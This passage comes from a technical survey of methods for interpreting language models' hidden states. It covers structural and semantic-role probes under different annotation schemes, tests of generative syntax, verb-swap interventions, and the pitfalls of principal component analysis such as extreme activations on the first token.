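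Probing in either direction does not show how a model uses the information. A feature could account for little of the variance in the hidden states and still determine which verb form the model predicts. Researchers can only test whether it does by intervening on those states.

### What the controls take for granted

The controls remove different explanations for a high score, and most leave at least one other open.

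| Control | Explanation it tests | What may still explain the score |
|---|---|---|
| Random tags | The probe memorises a tag for each word | Neighbouring words, meaning |
| Description length | The probe needs much training or many parameters | Any shortcut that is easy to learn |
| Filtered test sets | The probe has seen the test items in training | Neighbouring words, meaning |
| Nonsense words | The probe uses the meanings of words | Function words, endings, word order |
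| Generated sentences | Distance, depth or predictability affects the score | Shortcuts specific to the generated patterns |
| Encoding probe | Labels only repeat the identity of the word | Neighbouring words, position |

In all of these studies, the researchers keep the labels they started with. Hewitt and Liang drew their random tags from the treebank's 45 tags. Voita and Titov counted the bits needed to send the annotators' tags. In the Jabberwocky experiment, each nonsense sentence kept the tree of the original sentence, and Shen and colleagues took their categories from a parser.

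An invented category could therefore pass the same tests. Suppose a researcher created a tag for nouns that are the subject of a past-tense verb. "Keys" would get it in "The keys fell" but not in "The keys fall" or "She dropped the keys". No standard grammar has this part of speech. But if BERT's vectors contain enough information about subjects and tense, a probe could learn the tag easily. Memorising words would not be enough, since the same noun sometimes has the tag and sometimes doesn't. The probe could also still predict the tag in sentences made of nonsense words, because their endings still mark tense. The probe's success would show that BERT's vectors distinguish these nouns from others, but not that BERT treats them as a class. The same is true when the labels come from an established grammar.

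## How results change with the grammar used for the labels

To see how much depends on the labels, researchers can keep the model and the sentences and switch to another established grammar. SUD, the variant of UD in which function words are heads, gives them a second set of trees for UD's treebanks. The example sentence comes out like this:

| Word | Head in UD | Head in SUD |
|---|---|---|
| The | keys | keys |
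| keys | rusty | are |
| to | cabinet | keys |
| the | cabinet | cabinet |
| cabinet | keys | to |
| are | rusty | none (root) |
| rusty | none (root) | are |

If direction is ignored, the two trees share four of their six links. The other two connect "keys" to "rusty" and "cabinet" in UD, and to "are" and "to" in SUD. A probe that recovered one tree perfectly would therefore have a UUAS of 0.67 on the other. The lower score would not be evidence of a fault in the model, since linguists defend both analyses. If direction counts, only the two articles keep the same head.

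### Two kinds of tree in 13 languages

In *Do Neural Language Models Show Preferences for Syntactic Formalisms?*, Kulmizev, Ravishankar and colleagues (2020) trained structural probes on UD and SUD trees in 13 languages, using multilingual BERT and a separate ELMo for each language. To get directed trees, they combined Hewitt and Manning's distance and depth probes, then measured the share of words assigned the correct head.

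On average, UD trees were easier to recover than SUD trees from BERT's third layer upwards. The gap reached 3 points at layer 7, and 4 points when the probe received a learned mix of all layers. In layers 7 and 8, where the probes generally did best, UD led by more than 10 points in Italian and Japanese. SUD did better in Basque, Turkish and, to a lesser extent, Finnish, mainly in BERT's first four and last two layers. In layers 7 and 8, its lead was small in Basque and Turkish and almost zero in Finnish.

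Much of this pattern follows the shape of the trees. SUD puts prepositions and auxiliaries between content words, which makes the trees taller. For the example sentence, the longest path down from the root has three links in the UD tree and four in the SUD tree. The difference is much larger in languages with many adpositions (prepositions and their equivalents after the noun).

| Language | Adpositions, share of words | Average height, UD | Average height, SUD | Easier to recover |
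|---|---|---|---|---|
| Japanese | 25% | 4.4 | 8.2 | UD, by a wide margin |
| Italian | 14% | 4.2 | 6.3 | UD, by a wide margin |
| Chinese | 5% | 4.3 | 6.6 | UD |
| Korean | 2% | 3.9 | 4.1 | no clear difference |
| Finnish | 2% | 3.4 | 4.2 | SUD in some layers |
| Basque | 2% | 3.5 | 4.2 | SUD in some layers |

Across the 13 languages, the correlation between the increase in height and UD's lead was 0.82. The average distance between linked words in the sentence showed no such correlation.

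Kulmizev and colleagues conclude that the models' vectors fit UD better. But the probe may handle UD's flatter trees better, whatever the model has learned. Diego-Simón and colleagues later found that structural probes are less accurate on links deep in the tree, and taller trees have more of these. Testing an untrained network would help separate the two explanations, because a lead for UD there could not come from learning.

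UD's designers also had parsing in mind. Christopher Manning, who helped develop both UD and the structural probe, listed six requirements for UD, including that it must be "suitable for computer parsing with high accuracy" (reproduced in Schneider 2017, *Universal Dependencies for English*). If SUD trees were harder to predict by any method, higher probe scores for UD would be weak evidence about BERT. Kulmizev and colleagues checked this by training full parsers, which also adjust BERT itself. The parsers found the correct head for 89.9% of words under UD and 89.6% under SUD, a difference that was not statistically significant.

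The SUD treebanks in the experiment were converted from UD treebanks, so they inherit the UD annotators' decisions in unclear cases and may contain conversion errors. Such errors would lower SUD's scores, but they should also have hurt the full parsers, so the parsers' results make errors a less likely explanation for the gap between UD and SUD. Treebank size also made little difference. When Kulmizev and colleagues cut every treebank to the 3,664 sentences of the smallest, the gap stayed almost the same.

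The gap is also small compared with how much the trees differ. A perfect UD tree for the example sentence has most of its heads wrong by SUD's rules, yet probes trained on SUD scored within about 4 points of probes trained on UD. The same vectors contain enough information to recover either tree fairly well, so a high UD score is weak evidence that a model organises sentences in UD's way rather than SUD's.

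### Semantic roles and the layers where probes find them

The choice of scheme can also change where in a model a property appears to be. Kuznetsov and Gurevych (2020), in *A Matter of Framing*, studied semantic roles (who did what to whom). They compared three schemes that label "Mary" differently in "Mary bought a book":

- PropBank uses numbered roles, here Arg0, and stays close to syntax.
- VerbNet has about 30 roles for all verbs, here Agent, and groups verbs that behave alike in sentences.
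- FrameNet has separate roles for each type of situation, here Buyer.

Other researchers had already annotated the same English and German texts with all three schemes, so Kuznetsov and Gurevych could change the labels without changing the sentences. They trained linear edge probes on multilingual BERT. As in the pipeline experiments, each probe learned how much weight to give each layer, but here it learned separate weights for the verb and for the participant. They then compared these weights with those of probes for simpler tasks, such as identifying the word or naming its dependency relation. Their measure was the Kullback–Leibler divergence,

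$$D(p \,\|\, q) = \sum_\ell p_\ell \log \frac{p_\ell}{q_\ell}$$

where $p_\ell$ and $q_\ell$ are the weights that two probes give to layer $\ell$. It is zero if the weights are the same and grows as they diverge.

For the participant, such as "Mary", the probes mostly used the same layers as the probe for dependency relations, whatever the scheme. For the verb, the layers depended on the scheme. In English, the PropBank probe again used the dependency-relation layers. The VerbNet and FrameNet probes relied more on lower layers, which are best for identifying the word itself, although VerbNet's weights extended further into the syntactic layers than FrameNet's.

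Kuznetsov and Gurevych explain this by the information each scheme requires. To choose "Buyer", a probe needs information that the verb belongs to the buying group, while PropBank's Arg0 covers the most agent-like participant of almost any verb. The accuracy scores hardly show this difference. In English, they were 96% for PropBank, 94% for VerbNet and 92% for FrameNet.

Unlike the English PropBank probe, the German PropBank probe used the verb's lower layers, as the VerbNet and FrameNet probes did. This is probably because the German labels came from a corpus with FrameNet annotations, and their numbering is consistent within each FrameNet group of verbs instead of across all verbs. The number of labels cannot fully explain the difference, because German PropBank has only 10, fewer than the 23 VerbNet labels in the English data.

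These results complicate the pipeline that Tenney and colleagues reported using PropBank roles, in which semantic roles come after dependency relations. With FrameNet roles, part of the information the probe uses is in lower layers than the syntax. The layer where BERT represents semantic roles therefore depends on the labeling scheme, and naming the scheme may not be enough to identify the layer.

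### Sentences with the same dependency tree

Researchers can also keep a probe trained on dependency trees and test it on sentences that have the same dependency tree but different structures in generative grammar, the tradition that Noam Chomsky founded. If the probe's distances differ between these sentences, the hidden states must contain some distinction that the training distances do not describe.

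Kennedy (2025), in *Evidence of Generative Syntax in Large Language Models*, compared sentences such as "They wanted to annoy him" and "They seemed to annoy him". UD gives both the same tree, although "they" refers to the people who want something in the first sentence and has no role in the seeming in the second. English speakers can say "It seemed that they annoyed him", with an empty "it", but not "It wanted that they annoyed him". Generative linguists therefore say that the subject of "seemed" starts in the lower clause and moves up. Many also add a layer of structure above "to annoy him" in the complement of "wanted".

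Kennedy generated 33,120 sentences with six verbs of each kind and ran structural probes on eight models, from BERT to a Qwen2.5 model with 1.5 billion parameters. The extra layer should increase the distance from "they" to every word in the lower clause, but not the distance between "annoy" and "him". The averages are over all models:

| Word pair | Links in the dependency tree | Distance with "wanted" type | Distance with "seemed" type |
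|---|---|---|---|
| they, annoy | 2 | 2.04 | 1.82 |
| they, to | 3 | 2.86 | 2.74 |
| they, him | 3 | 2.98 | 2.76 |
| annoy, him | 1 | 1.50 | 1.50 |

The results fit the prediction except for "to", where the difference was significant within only two of the eight models. This is a problem for a purely structural explanation, because the extra layer lies above "to" and should push it away as much as the other words. Kennedy suspects that words with so little meaning encode structure differently.

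The difference could also come from meaning. "They tended to annoy him" means roughly that they usually annoyed him, so it would make sense for a model to connect "they" closely with "annoy". Kennedy accepts that the distances may reflect the additional role that "want" gives its subject, and argues that syntax and meaning are hard to separate here. Either way, the probe's distances differ between two groups of verbs that are annotated the same way in its training trees.

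In *Evidence of Hierarchically-Complex Syntactic Structure Within BERT’s Word Representations*, Kennedy used questions with complements of different sizes:

- "What did she see him eat?" has a bare verb.
- "What did she expect him to eat?" has an infinitive with "to".
- "What did she think he ate?" has a finite clause, one with a tensed verb.

In all three, "what" is the object of the last verb and one link away from it. In generative trees, the path between them is longest for the finite clause and shortest for the bare verb. Kennedy expected Hewitt and Manning's BERT-large probe to give distances in the same order.

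They did so only in part. Distances were clearly longer with finite clauses than with infinitives or bare verbs. Kennedy also reports longer distances for infinitives than for bare verbs, but the regression estimates, taken at face value, show this only when more than about seven words separate "what" from the verb. With fewer words, the infinitive has the shorter distance.

The analysis also covers only 4,034 of the 18,252 sentences, those in which the probe's tree linked "what" to the right verb. This favours sentences in which the two words were close. Kennedy acknowledges that BERT may simply distinguish finite from non-finite clauses, which would explain the clearest result without a hierarchy of three sizes.

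### Phases and a change of sign

In *Probing LLMs for Syntactic Structure Beyond Universal Dependencies*, Yuanhao Chen and Peter Chin used the same three types of question to test a more specific idea from Minimalism, the version of generative grammar that Chomsky developed in the 1990s. In Minimalism, a sentence is built from the inside out and closed off in stages called phases. In English, one kind of phase is a verb phrase with a place for the agent, and another is a full clause with a place for a word like "that". Once a phase is complete, later steps can reach only its outer edge. In "What did she think he ate?", "what" starts after "ate" and has to stop at the edge of every phase on its way to the front.

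By Chen and Chin's count, "what" crosses one phase boundary in the bare question, two in the infinitival one and three in the finite one. They predicted that "what" would be further from the lower subject ("him" or "he") the more boundaries it crossed.

Predicting the distance between the lower subject and its verb required a further assumption, because phase theory describes the steps of a derivation and not distances between vectors. The assumption was that a model represents words in the same completed phase as more closely connected. In "expect him to eat", a phase boundary separates "him" from "eat", so the distance between them should be longer than in "see him eat". A boundary also separates "he" from "ate" in "think he ate", but the full clause is a larger phase that contains both words. If the larger phase has the stronger effect, the distance should be shorter than in the bare question.

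Chen and Chin trained structural probes on an English UD treebank for every layer of 13 left-to-right models from the Gemma 3, Llama 3, Mistral and Qwen families, with 1 to 27 billion parameters. They used the probes to measure distances in 1,000 sets of three questions. In each model, at more than half of the layers, the distance between the lower subject and its verb was shorter than in the bare question when the clause was finite, typically by 0.10 to 0.29, and longer when it was infinitival, typically by 0.08 to 0.31. These changes are modest, as the distances are about 2 to 3.

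The distance from "what" to the lower subject was longest with finite clauses in every model. The increase for infinitives was smaller and less reliable. In ten models it was positive at most of the layers with a significant effect, and in the other three it was near zero or slightly negative.

The number of words in between cannot by itself explain the change of sign, because "him" and "eat" are adjacent in the bare question, as are "he" and "ate" in the finite one. But the main verbs also differ, and "think" may affect the following words differently from "expect" because of what the verbs mean. Chen and Chin therefore ran a control with "expect" in both sentences: "What did she expect he ate?" and "What did she expect him to eat?" The infinitival distance was still longer than the finite one in all 13 models, by 0.19 to 0.39. However, "expect" cannot take a bare verb, so the control tests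 only the difference between the infinitival and finite types. When they compared the finite sentences with the original bare ones, the finite distance was shorter in nine models and slightly longer in four.

### Changing the main verb inside the model

The sentences still differ in their words, such as "he" and "him". To remove these differences, Chen and Chin kept the text fixed and changed a hidden state. They ran a model on "What did she expect him to eat?" and, at an early layer, replaced its hidden state for "expect" with the one for "think" from the matching finite question. Later layers then processed the original words as if the main verb took a finite clause. If the model tracks phases, "what" should move away from "him", while "him" and "eat" should move closer together. The reverse swap should have the opposite effects.

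In Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters, replacing "expect" with "think" increased the distance from "what" to the lower subject by 0.22 and reduced the distance between that subject and its verb by 0.37. The reverse swap reduced the first distance by 0.41 and increased the second by 0.49.

In 8 of the 13 models, both distances changed as predicted in both directions of the swap. In three others, they did so in only one direction. In the last two, Gemma 3 with 1 billion parameters and Qwen2.5 with 7 billion, the distance from "what" changed opposite to the prediction in both directions of the swap. Swapping verbs of the same type, such as "think" and "believe", had much smaller effects in most models, with no consistent direction. The counts may be somewhat too high, because Chen and Chin took the largest significant change from up to three neighbouring layers.

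The swap shows that the state for the main verb influences how later layers represent the lower clause, and that the difference does not come only from the visible words. The swap does not show whether the model uses these distances to predict words, and Chen and Chin leave that question open.

### Could ordinary UD distances explain the result?

The argument for phases depends on the lower subject and its verb being equally far apart in the dependency trees for all three versions of an item. Chen and Chin intended a single link to join the two words in each tree. They checked the distances with an automatic parser, which gave the same distance in all three versions for 98.8% of the items.

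The Universal Dependencies (UD) guidelines give a different tree. On their *xcomp* page, "them" is the object of "expect" in "We expect them to change their minds", so the path from "them" to "change" runs through "expect" and has two links. Kennedy's dependency trees treat "see him eat" in the same way. In *iobj/obj (with ccomp and xcomp) consistency in matrix verb annotations* (tzshi, 2018), a discussion of the English UD treebank, one participant defends this analysis for "make" and "let", two of the four main verbs in Chen and Chin's bare questions.

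| Question | Lower subject to verb, intended trees | Lower subject to verb, UD guidelines | "What" to lower subject, UD guidelines |
|---|---|---|---|
| What did she see him eat? | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| What did she expect him to eat? | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| What did she think he ate? | 1 | 1 | 2 |

Under these rules, a probe that had learned UD's convention would place "he" and "ate" closer together than "him" and "eat", as Chen and Chin found. The longer distance in the infinitival question could come from the word "to", since structural probes are sensitive to the number of words between the two being measured. Together, these two effects could explain the change of sign without phases. The same-verb control does not rule this out, because "he ate" and "him to eat" differ in both respects.

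Chen and Chin mention in a footnote that linguists can attach "him" to the main verb, but say they verified that the distances were equal for every item. However, they checked the distances in the parser's trees, while the probes learned from the treebank's trees. Measuring the distances in treebank sentences with "expect", "see" and "let" would be a more direct check.

UD's distances could explain why "him" and "eat" moved closer at the same time, but not why "what" moved away from the lower subject. By UD's rules, "what" should be closer to the lower subject in finite questions than in the other two types, but it was further away in all 13 models. Swapping a finite-clause verb into an infinitival question also increased that distance in most models. The distance from "what" is therefore better evidence of something beyond the training trees than the change of sign, which Chen and Chin present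 as their main result.

It is less clear that the distances reflect phases, which Chen and Chin call "one possible account". Phase theory does not determine whether the larger phase in "think he ate" should outweigh the boundary inside it, so it could have explained a longer distance about as easily.

Generative linguists also disagree about how to analyse the bare question. Kennedy analyses "him eat" as the kind of verb phrase that Minimalism treats as a phase, while Chen and Chin analyse it as a smaller unit that is not a phase. On Kennedy's analysis, the bare and infinitival questions have the same number of phases, so the number of phases cannot explain the difference between them. Chen and Chin reply that the comparison of finite with infinitival clauses does not depend on how "him eat" is analysed.

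A simpler description is that the models distinguish finite clauses from other complements. Traditional grammar makes that distinction, and so do UD's relation labels, which separate "think he ate" from "expect him to eat". The structural probe was trained on distances without those labels, so for these questions it captures more than its training target but not necessarily more than UD. Kennedy's comparison of "wanted" and "seemed" does go beyond UD, which gives those sentences the same links and labels.

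As critics say, the annotation scheme affects a probe's scores and the layers it relies on. But the probe does not only reproduce the distances it was trained on, because it placed "they" at a different distance from "annoy" after "wanted" than after "seemed", although the scheme gives the same distance in both cases. Researchers can use such differences to detect structure that the annotators left out. They still need a theory to decide which sentences to compare, and the distances alone do not determine whether to describe the difference in terms of phases, finiteness or meaning.

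## Principal component analysis of transformer vectors

All the probes described so far learn from annotated words or trees, even when researchers use them to look for structure that the annotation lacks. Principal component analysis (PCA) uses only the hidden states.

### From hidden states to components

The researcher first chooses a layer and a set of $n$ tokens, and stores their hidden states $h_1, \dots, h_n$. Subtracting the average $\bar h$ from each one centres the data, so that only the differences between tokens remain. The next step is to compute the covariance matrix:

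$$C = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} (h_i - \bar h)(h_i - \bar h)^\top$$

For the smaller BERT this matrix has 768 rows and 768 columns. An entry on the diagonal is the variance of one neuron, and any other entry measures how far two neurons rise and fall together. The principal components are the eigenvectors of $C$, the directions $v_k$ that the matrix stretches or shrinks without turning:

$$C v_k = \lambda_k v_k$$

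If each $v_k$ has length 1, the eigenvalue $\lambda_k$ is the variance of the data along $v_k$. The researcher sorts the components from the largest eigenvalue to the smallest. They are all perpendicular to one another, and each has the largest variance of any direction perpendicular to the ones before it. A token's score on component $k$ is its position along that direction, $v_k \cdot (h_i - \bar h)$. The component's explained variance is its share of the total:

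$$\frac{\lambda_k}{\sum_j \lambda_j}$$

To interpret a component, researchers usually sort the tokens by score and look at the words or sentences at each end. If one end had only plural nouns and the other only singular nouns, they would conclude that the component represents grammatical number.

### Large variance and grammatical relevance

Suppose each of a model's hidden states has only two numbers. The first depends on sentence length, and the second on whether the word is a noun or a verb.

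| Word | Hidden state |
|---|---|
| Verb in a short sentence | (−3, −1) |
| Noun in a short sentence | (−3, 1) |
| Verb in a long sentence | (3, −1) |
| Noun in a long sentence | (3, 1) |

The average is already zero, and the covariance matrix is

$$C = \begin{pmatrix} 9 & 0 \\ 0 & 1 \end{pmatrix}$$

The first component is therefore the direction (1, 0), with an explained variance of $9/(9+1) = 90\%$. Each of its extremes contains one noun and one verb. A researcher who looked only at this component would find sentence length but not part of speech. Yet a linear probe with the weights (0, 1) gives every noun a score of 1 and every verb a score of −1, so it classifies them all correctly. A probe trained on only the first component could do no better than guessing.

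The order of the components depends on how large the numbers are. If the second number were 4 or −4 instead of 1 or −1, its variance would be 16 and the noun–verb direction would come first, but a probe would be just as accurate. A later layer can also make up for small numbers with large weights, so a direction with little variance may still affect the model's output.

In real hidden states, part of speech also accounts for little of the variation. *Everyone Was Right* (2026) separates the effect of the particular word from that of its part of speech in six language models. The word effect ranged from 0.66 to 0.85, and the part-of-speech effect from only 0.04 to 0.08. The two were almost perpendicular, since removing the part-of-speech direction left more than 99% of the word effect intact. A probe can easily detect a small, separate difference like this, but PCA may rank it far down its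 list of components.

### What varies most in BERT's sentence vectors

Nikolaev and Padó (2023), in *The Universe of Utterances According to BERT*, chose PCA to avoid deciding in advance which linguistic categories to look for. They ran the smaller BERT on 6,507 English sentences from the GUM corpus and examined two vectors that might summarise a sentence. The first belongs to the sentence token, a marker at the start of every input. Part of BERT's training was to predict from this vector whether one passage followed another. The second belongs to the root of the dependency tree, usually the main predicate. For the root, they took the output of the feed-forward network in layers 3, 6 and 11.

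Nikolaev and Padó adapted a 2021 method from Geva and colleagues, who picked random neurons in a left-to-right model and read the inputs that produced the highest values in them. The values of many BERT neurons rise and fall together, so Nikolaev and Padó used principal components instead of single neurons. For each kind of vector, they read the sentences with the highest and lowest scores on the first five components.

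| Vector | Variance explained by first component | By first three |
|---|---|---|
| Root word, layer 3 | 3% | 8% |
| Root word, layer 6 | 5% | 10% |
| Root word, layer 11 | 25% | 36% |
| Sentence token | over 50% | 76% |

Nikolaev and Padó infer from these figures that BERT discards more and more information as it processes a sentence. But a component's share can also grow because its numbers get larger. Tripling the first number in the four-word example raises its share from 90% to 99% and leaves the difference between nouns and verbs intact.

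For the sentence token, four of the five components correlated with sentence length, most strongly the third (0.57). Three of them also correlated with the number of rare words, at 0.2 or higher. The sentences at the extremes differed in more than length and rare words. One end of the first component had bare noun phrases such as "High school career", and one end of the second had conversational replies such as "Yeah, I bet." The fourth component picked out sentences that open a quotation without closing it. Nikolaev and Padó conclude that the sentence token distinguishes types of sentences that tend to appear in particular contexts. This distinction would help BERT predict whether one passage follows another, and it has little to do with what the sentences mean.

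The root words gave an equally mixed picture:

| Layer | What sentences at some of the extremes had in common |
|---|---|
| 3 | "have" as the main verb; "said" with quotation marks; "know" in the present tense; forms of "go" and "come" |
| 6 | very short sentences; verbs of saying; verbs of creation such as "build"; imperatives |
| 11 | recipes and other instructions; short or unfinished sentences; "there is", "it's" and "I'm" |

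The first component again correlated with sentence length, at −0.62 in layer 6 and 0.57 in layer 11. The sign is arbitrary, because a component can point either way. Other components had no obvious interpretation, including the third and fifth in layer 11. Sometimes the two ends of a component seemed unrelated. In layer 3, for example, one component had "know" at one end and "go" and "come" at the other. Nikolaev and Padó call the groups "natural classes", meaning clusters that share a combination of several features.

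They argue that these results challenge the claim that BERT rediscovers the classical pipeline. If it did, they say, the components should progress from word forms and syntax in the lower layers to sentence meaning in the higher ones. But they found components reflecting sentence length and particular words even in layer 11. They attribute this to BERT's training tasks, which reward attention to such features.

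The results count against the idea that BERT's upper layers are organised mainly by meaning. They don't contradict the probing results behind the pipeline claim, because a probe can use directions with very little variance. The first three components cover only 36% of the variance of root words in layer 11 and 8% in layer 3, so most of the variation remained unexamined. Nikolaev and Padó also looked at only one vector per sentence, while semantic roles and coreference are relations between two parts of a sentence.

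Their analysis also relied on a linguistic annotation scheme, because they took the root words from Universal Dependencies trees. For "The keys to the cabinet are rusty", they would have analysed the vector for "rusty". In an SUD tree the root is "are", so with SUD trees they would have analysed a form of "be" for this sentence and for every other sentence that uses "be" to link a subject to an adjective or noun. A sample with so many forms of one verb would probably have different principal components.

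Nikolaev and Padó manually interpreted the sentences with extreme scores. They acknowledge that this makes it hard to support their conclusions with numbers, and that sentences with scores in the middle range may form further groups they did not see.

### Components that match parts of speech

Studies of word vectors that don't depend on context have found components that correspond more closely to grammar. Musil (2019), in *Examining Structure of Word Embeddings with PCA*, compared vectors for Czech words from systems that translate between Czech and English, from word2vec (a small network that learns to predict neighbouring words), and from a network that classifies film reviews as positive or negative.

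Musil first trained probes to predict parts of speech. Their accuracy was 93 to 98% for all the translation systems and 95% for word2vec, which suggests that these models represent parts of speech about equally well. The models' principal components were much less alike. For each part of speech, Musil marked every word in that class 1 and every other word 0, then correlated these values with the words' scores on each component.

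| Source of the vectors | What the components separated |
|---|---|
| Czech-to-English translation system | First: nouns from verbs. Third: adjectives from nouns and verbs |
| English-to-Czech translation system | First: adjectives from nouns. Second: verbs from nouns and adjectives |
| word2vec | Third to fifth: nouns from verbs, with separate clusters for infinitives and modal verbs |
| Film reviews | First: positive from negative words. Second: intense from neutral words |

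Both translation systems in the table are recurrent networks. The Czech-to-English system had the same structure after training from different random starting points. Musil suggests that a system that has to produce grammatical Czech needs part-of-speech information more than one that only has to process it as input. In the film-review network, no component correlated above 0.07 with any part of speech, and training the probe failed.

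Musil calls a match with a leading component a stronger result than a successful classifier, because it shows how the whole space is organised. Mareček's slides for a talk on the same research, *Searching for Linguistic Structures in Neural Networks* (2019), state the underlying assumption that anything correlating with the highest components is "possibly very important" for the task. The film-review vectors fit that assumption well. But Musil also reintroduced grammatical labels after the PCA by testing each component against ten Czech parts of speech, and left out words that can belong to more than one of them, which would have been the hardest to categorise.

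Babazhanova, Tezekbayev and Assylbekov (2021), in *Geometric Probing of Word Vectors*, extended the comparison to BERT. They used a procedure that trains a linear classifier for a property, removes the directions it relied on, and repeats until no linear classifier can do better than always guessing the most common label. The removed directions represent the property. They collected such directions for parts of speech and for names of people, places and organisations, and added an equal number of random directions. For each principal component, they recorded which of the three sets contained the closest match.

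In both BERT and a word2vec-type model, the closest match to a component came from the part-of-speech set more often than from the set for names. Both sets did better than random directions on the first 20 components. Babazhanova and colleagues conclude that parts of speech have more influence on what these models learn. However, their count shows only which set came closest to each component, and even the closest match may point in quite a different direction from the component. Parts of speech also extended beyond the leading components. In the word2vec-type model, the procedure removed 200 part-of-speech directions before stopping, as many as the vectors have dimensions.

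A component that matches a linguistic category may reflect the training text more than the model's task. *Hierarchical Concept Geometry in Language Models Emerges from Word Co-occurrence* (2026) examines categories of meaning in WordNet, a database that arranges concepts into broader and narrower categories. In word2vec and in the vectors that Google's Gemma model uses to choose its next word, the leading components separate broad categories and later ones separate narrower categories. The paper derives this pattern for word2vec from a single assumption, that words closer together in WordNet appear together more often. It concludes that the organisation "may be useful for function, but is not driven by it." If the same is true of nouns and verbs, their separation along a leading component would be weak evidence that the model needs the distinction.

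### The first token and a few very large numbers

The largest principal component of a transformer's hidden states may have almost nothing to do with words. In *All Bark and No Bite*, Timkey and van Schijndel (2021) found that one to five neurons dominate the usual measures of similarity between hidden states in the transformers BERT, RoBERTa, GPT-2 and XLNet. In XLNet's last layer, one neuron averaged 180, while the others averaged about −0.1 with a standard deviation of 0.8. In BERT's eleventh layer, removing a single neuron almost completely changed which pairs of words were similar.

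These "rogue" neurons responded mainly to full stops and to the first position in the text. Setting them to zero in the last layer of GPT-2 or XLNet hardly changed the models' predictions. Centring removes a neuron's high average but not its large variance, so it wasn't enough in the last layers of these two models. Standardising the data, which also divides each neuron's values by their standard deviation, worked best. Similarities between word vectors then agreed better with human judgements in all but BERT's early layers. Removing the first seven principal components usually helped too, but the result depended heavily on how many were removed.

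Without centring, PCA mostly finds what all the vectors have in common. Wang, Dong and Shang (2021), in *"Average" Approximates "First Principal Component"?*, found that the first component pointed in almost exactly the same direction as the average hidden state in the last layer of BERT, RoBERTa and XLNet, and that this also held in untrained networks. Their derivation centres the numbers within each vector instead of subtracting the average vector, so the average stays in the data. If every hidden state in the four-word example had a third number equal to 10, that number would account for $100/110 = 91\%$ of the total in uncentred data, although it is the same for all four words.

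Centring cannot correct for a few tokens with extreme values. If one token in a hundred had a value of 100 on some neuron and all the others had 0, that neuron's variance would be 99. Next to variances of 9 and 1, it would provide about 91% of the total. Delisle and Tan (2026), in *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders*, report the same effect in the middle layers of ten language models, where the first component explained between 70% and 99.9% of the variance. They also repeated the analysis without the first token of each text:

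| Model | First component, all tokens | First component, without the first token |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 96.7% | 3.9% |
| Llama 3.1, 8 billion parameters | 96.6% | 2.9% |
| Gemma 2, 2 billion | 76.5% | 66.7% |
| Pythia, 1.4 billion | 95.7% | 91.6% |
| Qwen2.5, 7 billion | 99.9% | 99.7% |

In GPT-2 and Llama, nearly all of the first component came from one token per text. In Gemma 2, the share fell to 14.9% when Delisle and Tan also left out the tokenizer's special markers. In Pythia and Qwen, the extreme values also occur at later tokens, so dropping the first token makes little difference.

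Delisle and Tan then found that the component predicted at most about 1% of the variation in word frequency in any of the eight models they tested, while the rest of the hidden state predicted over 90%. The component predicted 17 to 26% of the variation in a token's position. They did not test grammatical labels, but a direction that contains so little information about which word is present is unlikely to contain much about its part of speech.

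The models nevertheless depend on this component. When Delisle and Tan set it to its average value for all tokens, the models' prediction error rose, for example from 2.58 to 8.44 in Qwen2.5. In GPT-2 and Llama 3.1, using the average for each position instead left the error almost unchanged, so those two models depend on the component to mark the first token but not on its variation between texts. Neither the component's large variance nor its important function is evidence that it represents grammar.

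The component's share also varies widely between layers. In the Pythia model with 160 million parameters, it rose from 5% in the input vectors to 93% in the early middle layers, then fell to 6% just before the output. In untrained copies, it stayed at about 4 to 5%. The network cannot recover information it has discarded, so Pythia's rise and fall is further reason to doubt that explained variance measures how much information BERT has lost.

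Extreme values probably also explain why published figures disagree so much. *Functional Subspace, where language models can use vector algebra to solve problems* (2026) reports that 30 components cover 40 to 90% of the variance in six models, and interprets this as a sign that the models work in a space of few dimensions. According to *Model Internal Sleuthing* (2025), some models need only one or two components to cover 50 to 90% in their middle layers, while others need hundreds. The models that need few are the ones with very large values, such as a small Qwen2.5 whose values reach about 8,000. A low number of components may therefore reflect a few extreme tokens more than how the model represents language.

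### Using PCA to draw pictures

Researchers also use PCA to plot vectors. To draw syntax trees from BERT-large, Coenen and colleagues multiplied its hidden states by the structural probe's matrix, used PCA to reduce the result to two dimensions, and joined the words that the Penn Treebank links. They used dotted lines to mark unlinked words that were much closer together than expected. The pictures look like distorted parse trees, but the relevant directions came from training the probe on annotated trees, and PCA only determined the two-dimensional view of them.

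Researchers can also use labels after the PCA. *Steering the Language Axis* (2026) computes 150 components without labels for sentences in two languages, then uses the language labels to pick the component on which the languages differ most. With 150 candidates, there is a good chance that one separates the languages fairly well.

Ning, Rangaraju and Kuo (2025), in *Visualizing LLM Latent Space Geometry Through Dimensionality Reduction*, used PCA to plot vectors from GPT-2 and an early Llama model with 7 billion parameters. They recorded the vectors at six points in every layer while the models processed passages from old books. In the middle layers, the outputs of attention and of the feed-forward networks occupied separate regions. The hidden states moved gradually from layer to layer. GPT-2's hidden states traced a helix as the position in the text increased, because GPT-2 adds a learned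 vector for each position to its input. Llama handles position inside its attention step and showed no helix.

None of these patterns is grammatical, and the way Ning and colleagues prepared the data made it unlikely that grammar would show. For most pictures they averaged the vectors at each position over all the passages. This averages a noun at position 50 in one passage with a verb or preposition at position 50 in another, which leaves mainly the effects of position and layer. They also skipped the centring step to keep the origin in place. For many pictures they scaled the vectors to equal length, because the longer vectors of the later layers otherwise hid everything else. They usually left out the first token for the same reason.

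These choices were reasonable for a study of position and layers. A researcher studying parts of speech would need different ones, such as averaging the vectors for each word across its occurrences.

### Choices that take the place of labels

PCA does not require a list of categories, but its results depend on other decisions, such as the choice of corpus. Nikolaev and Padó found recipes at one end of a component because their corpus contains instructions, and news reports might have produced a different component. The choice of tokens can matter even more, as the effect of the first token in GPT-2 and Llama shows.

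Scaling changes the order of the components and can remove it altogether. If a researcher standardises the four-word example, both numbers have a variance of 1 and every direction has the same variance. PCA then cannot rank sentence length, the noun–verb difference or any mixture of the two above the others. Standardising stops rogue neurons from dominating the analysis, but a researcher who does it assumes that all neurons deserve equal weight.

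PCA also assumes that the interesting directions are perpendicular. A model may represent properties in non-perpendicular directions, particularly if it has more properties than dimensions. If the true direction for a property were at 60 degrees to the first component, no later component could match it. *Partially canonical axes in large language model representations* (De Varda, D'Elia and colleagues, 2026) provides some evidence on how much this restriction matters. They measured how well single axes in 12 language models correlate with linguistic features, including whether a sentence is grammatical. The models' own neurons did slightly better than randomly rotated axes, by 0.02 for the grammatical contrasts, but much worse than the best set of perpendicular axes.

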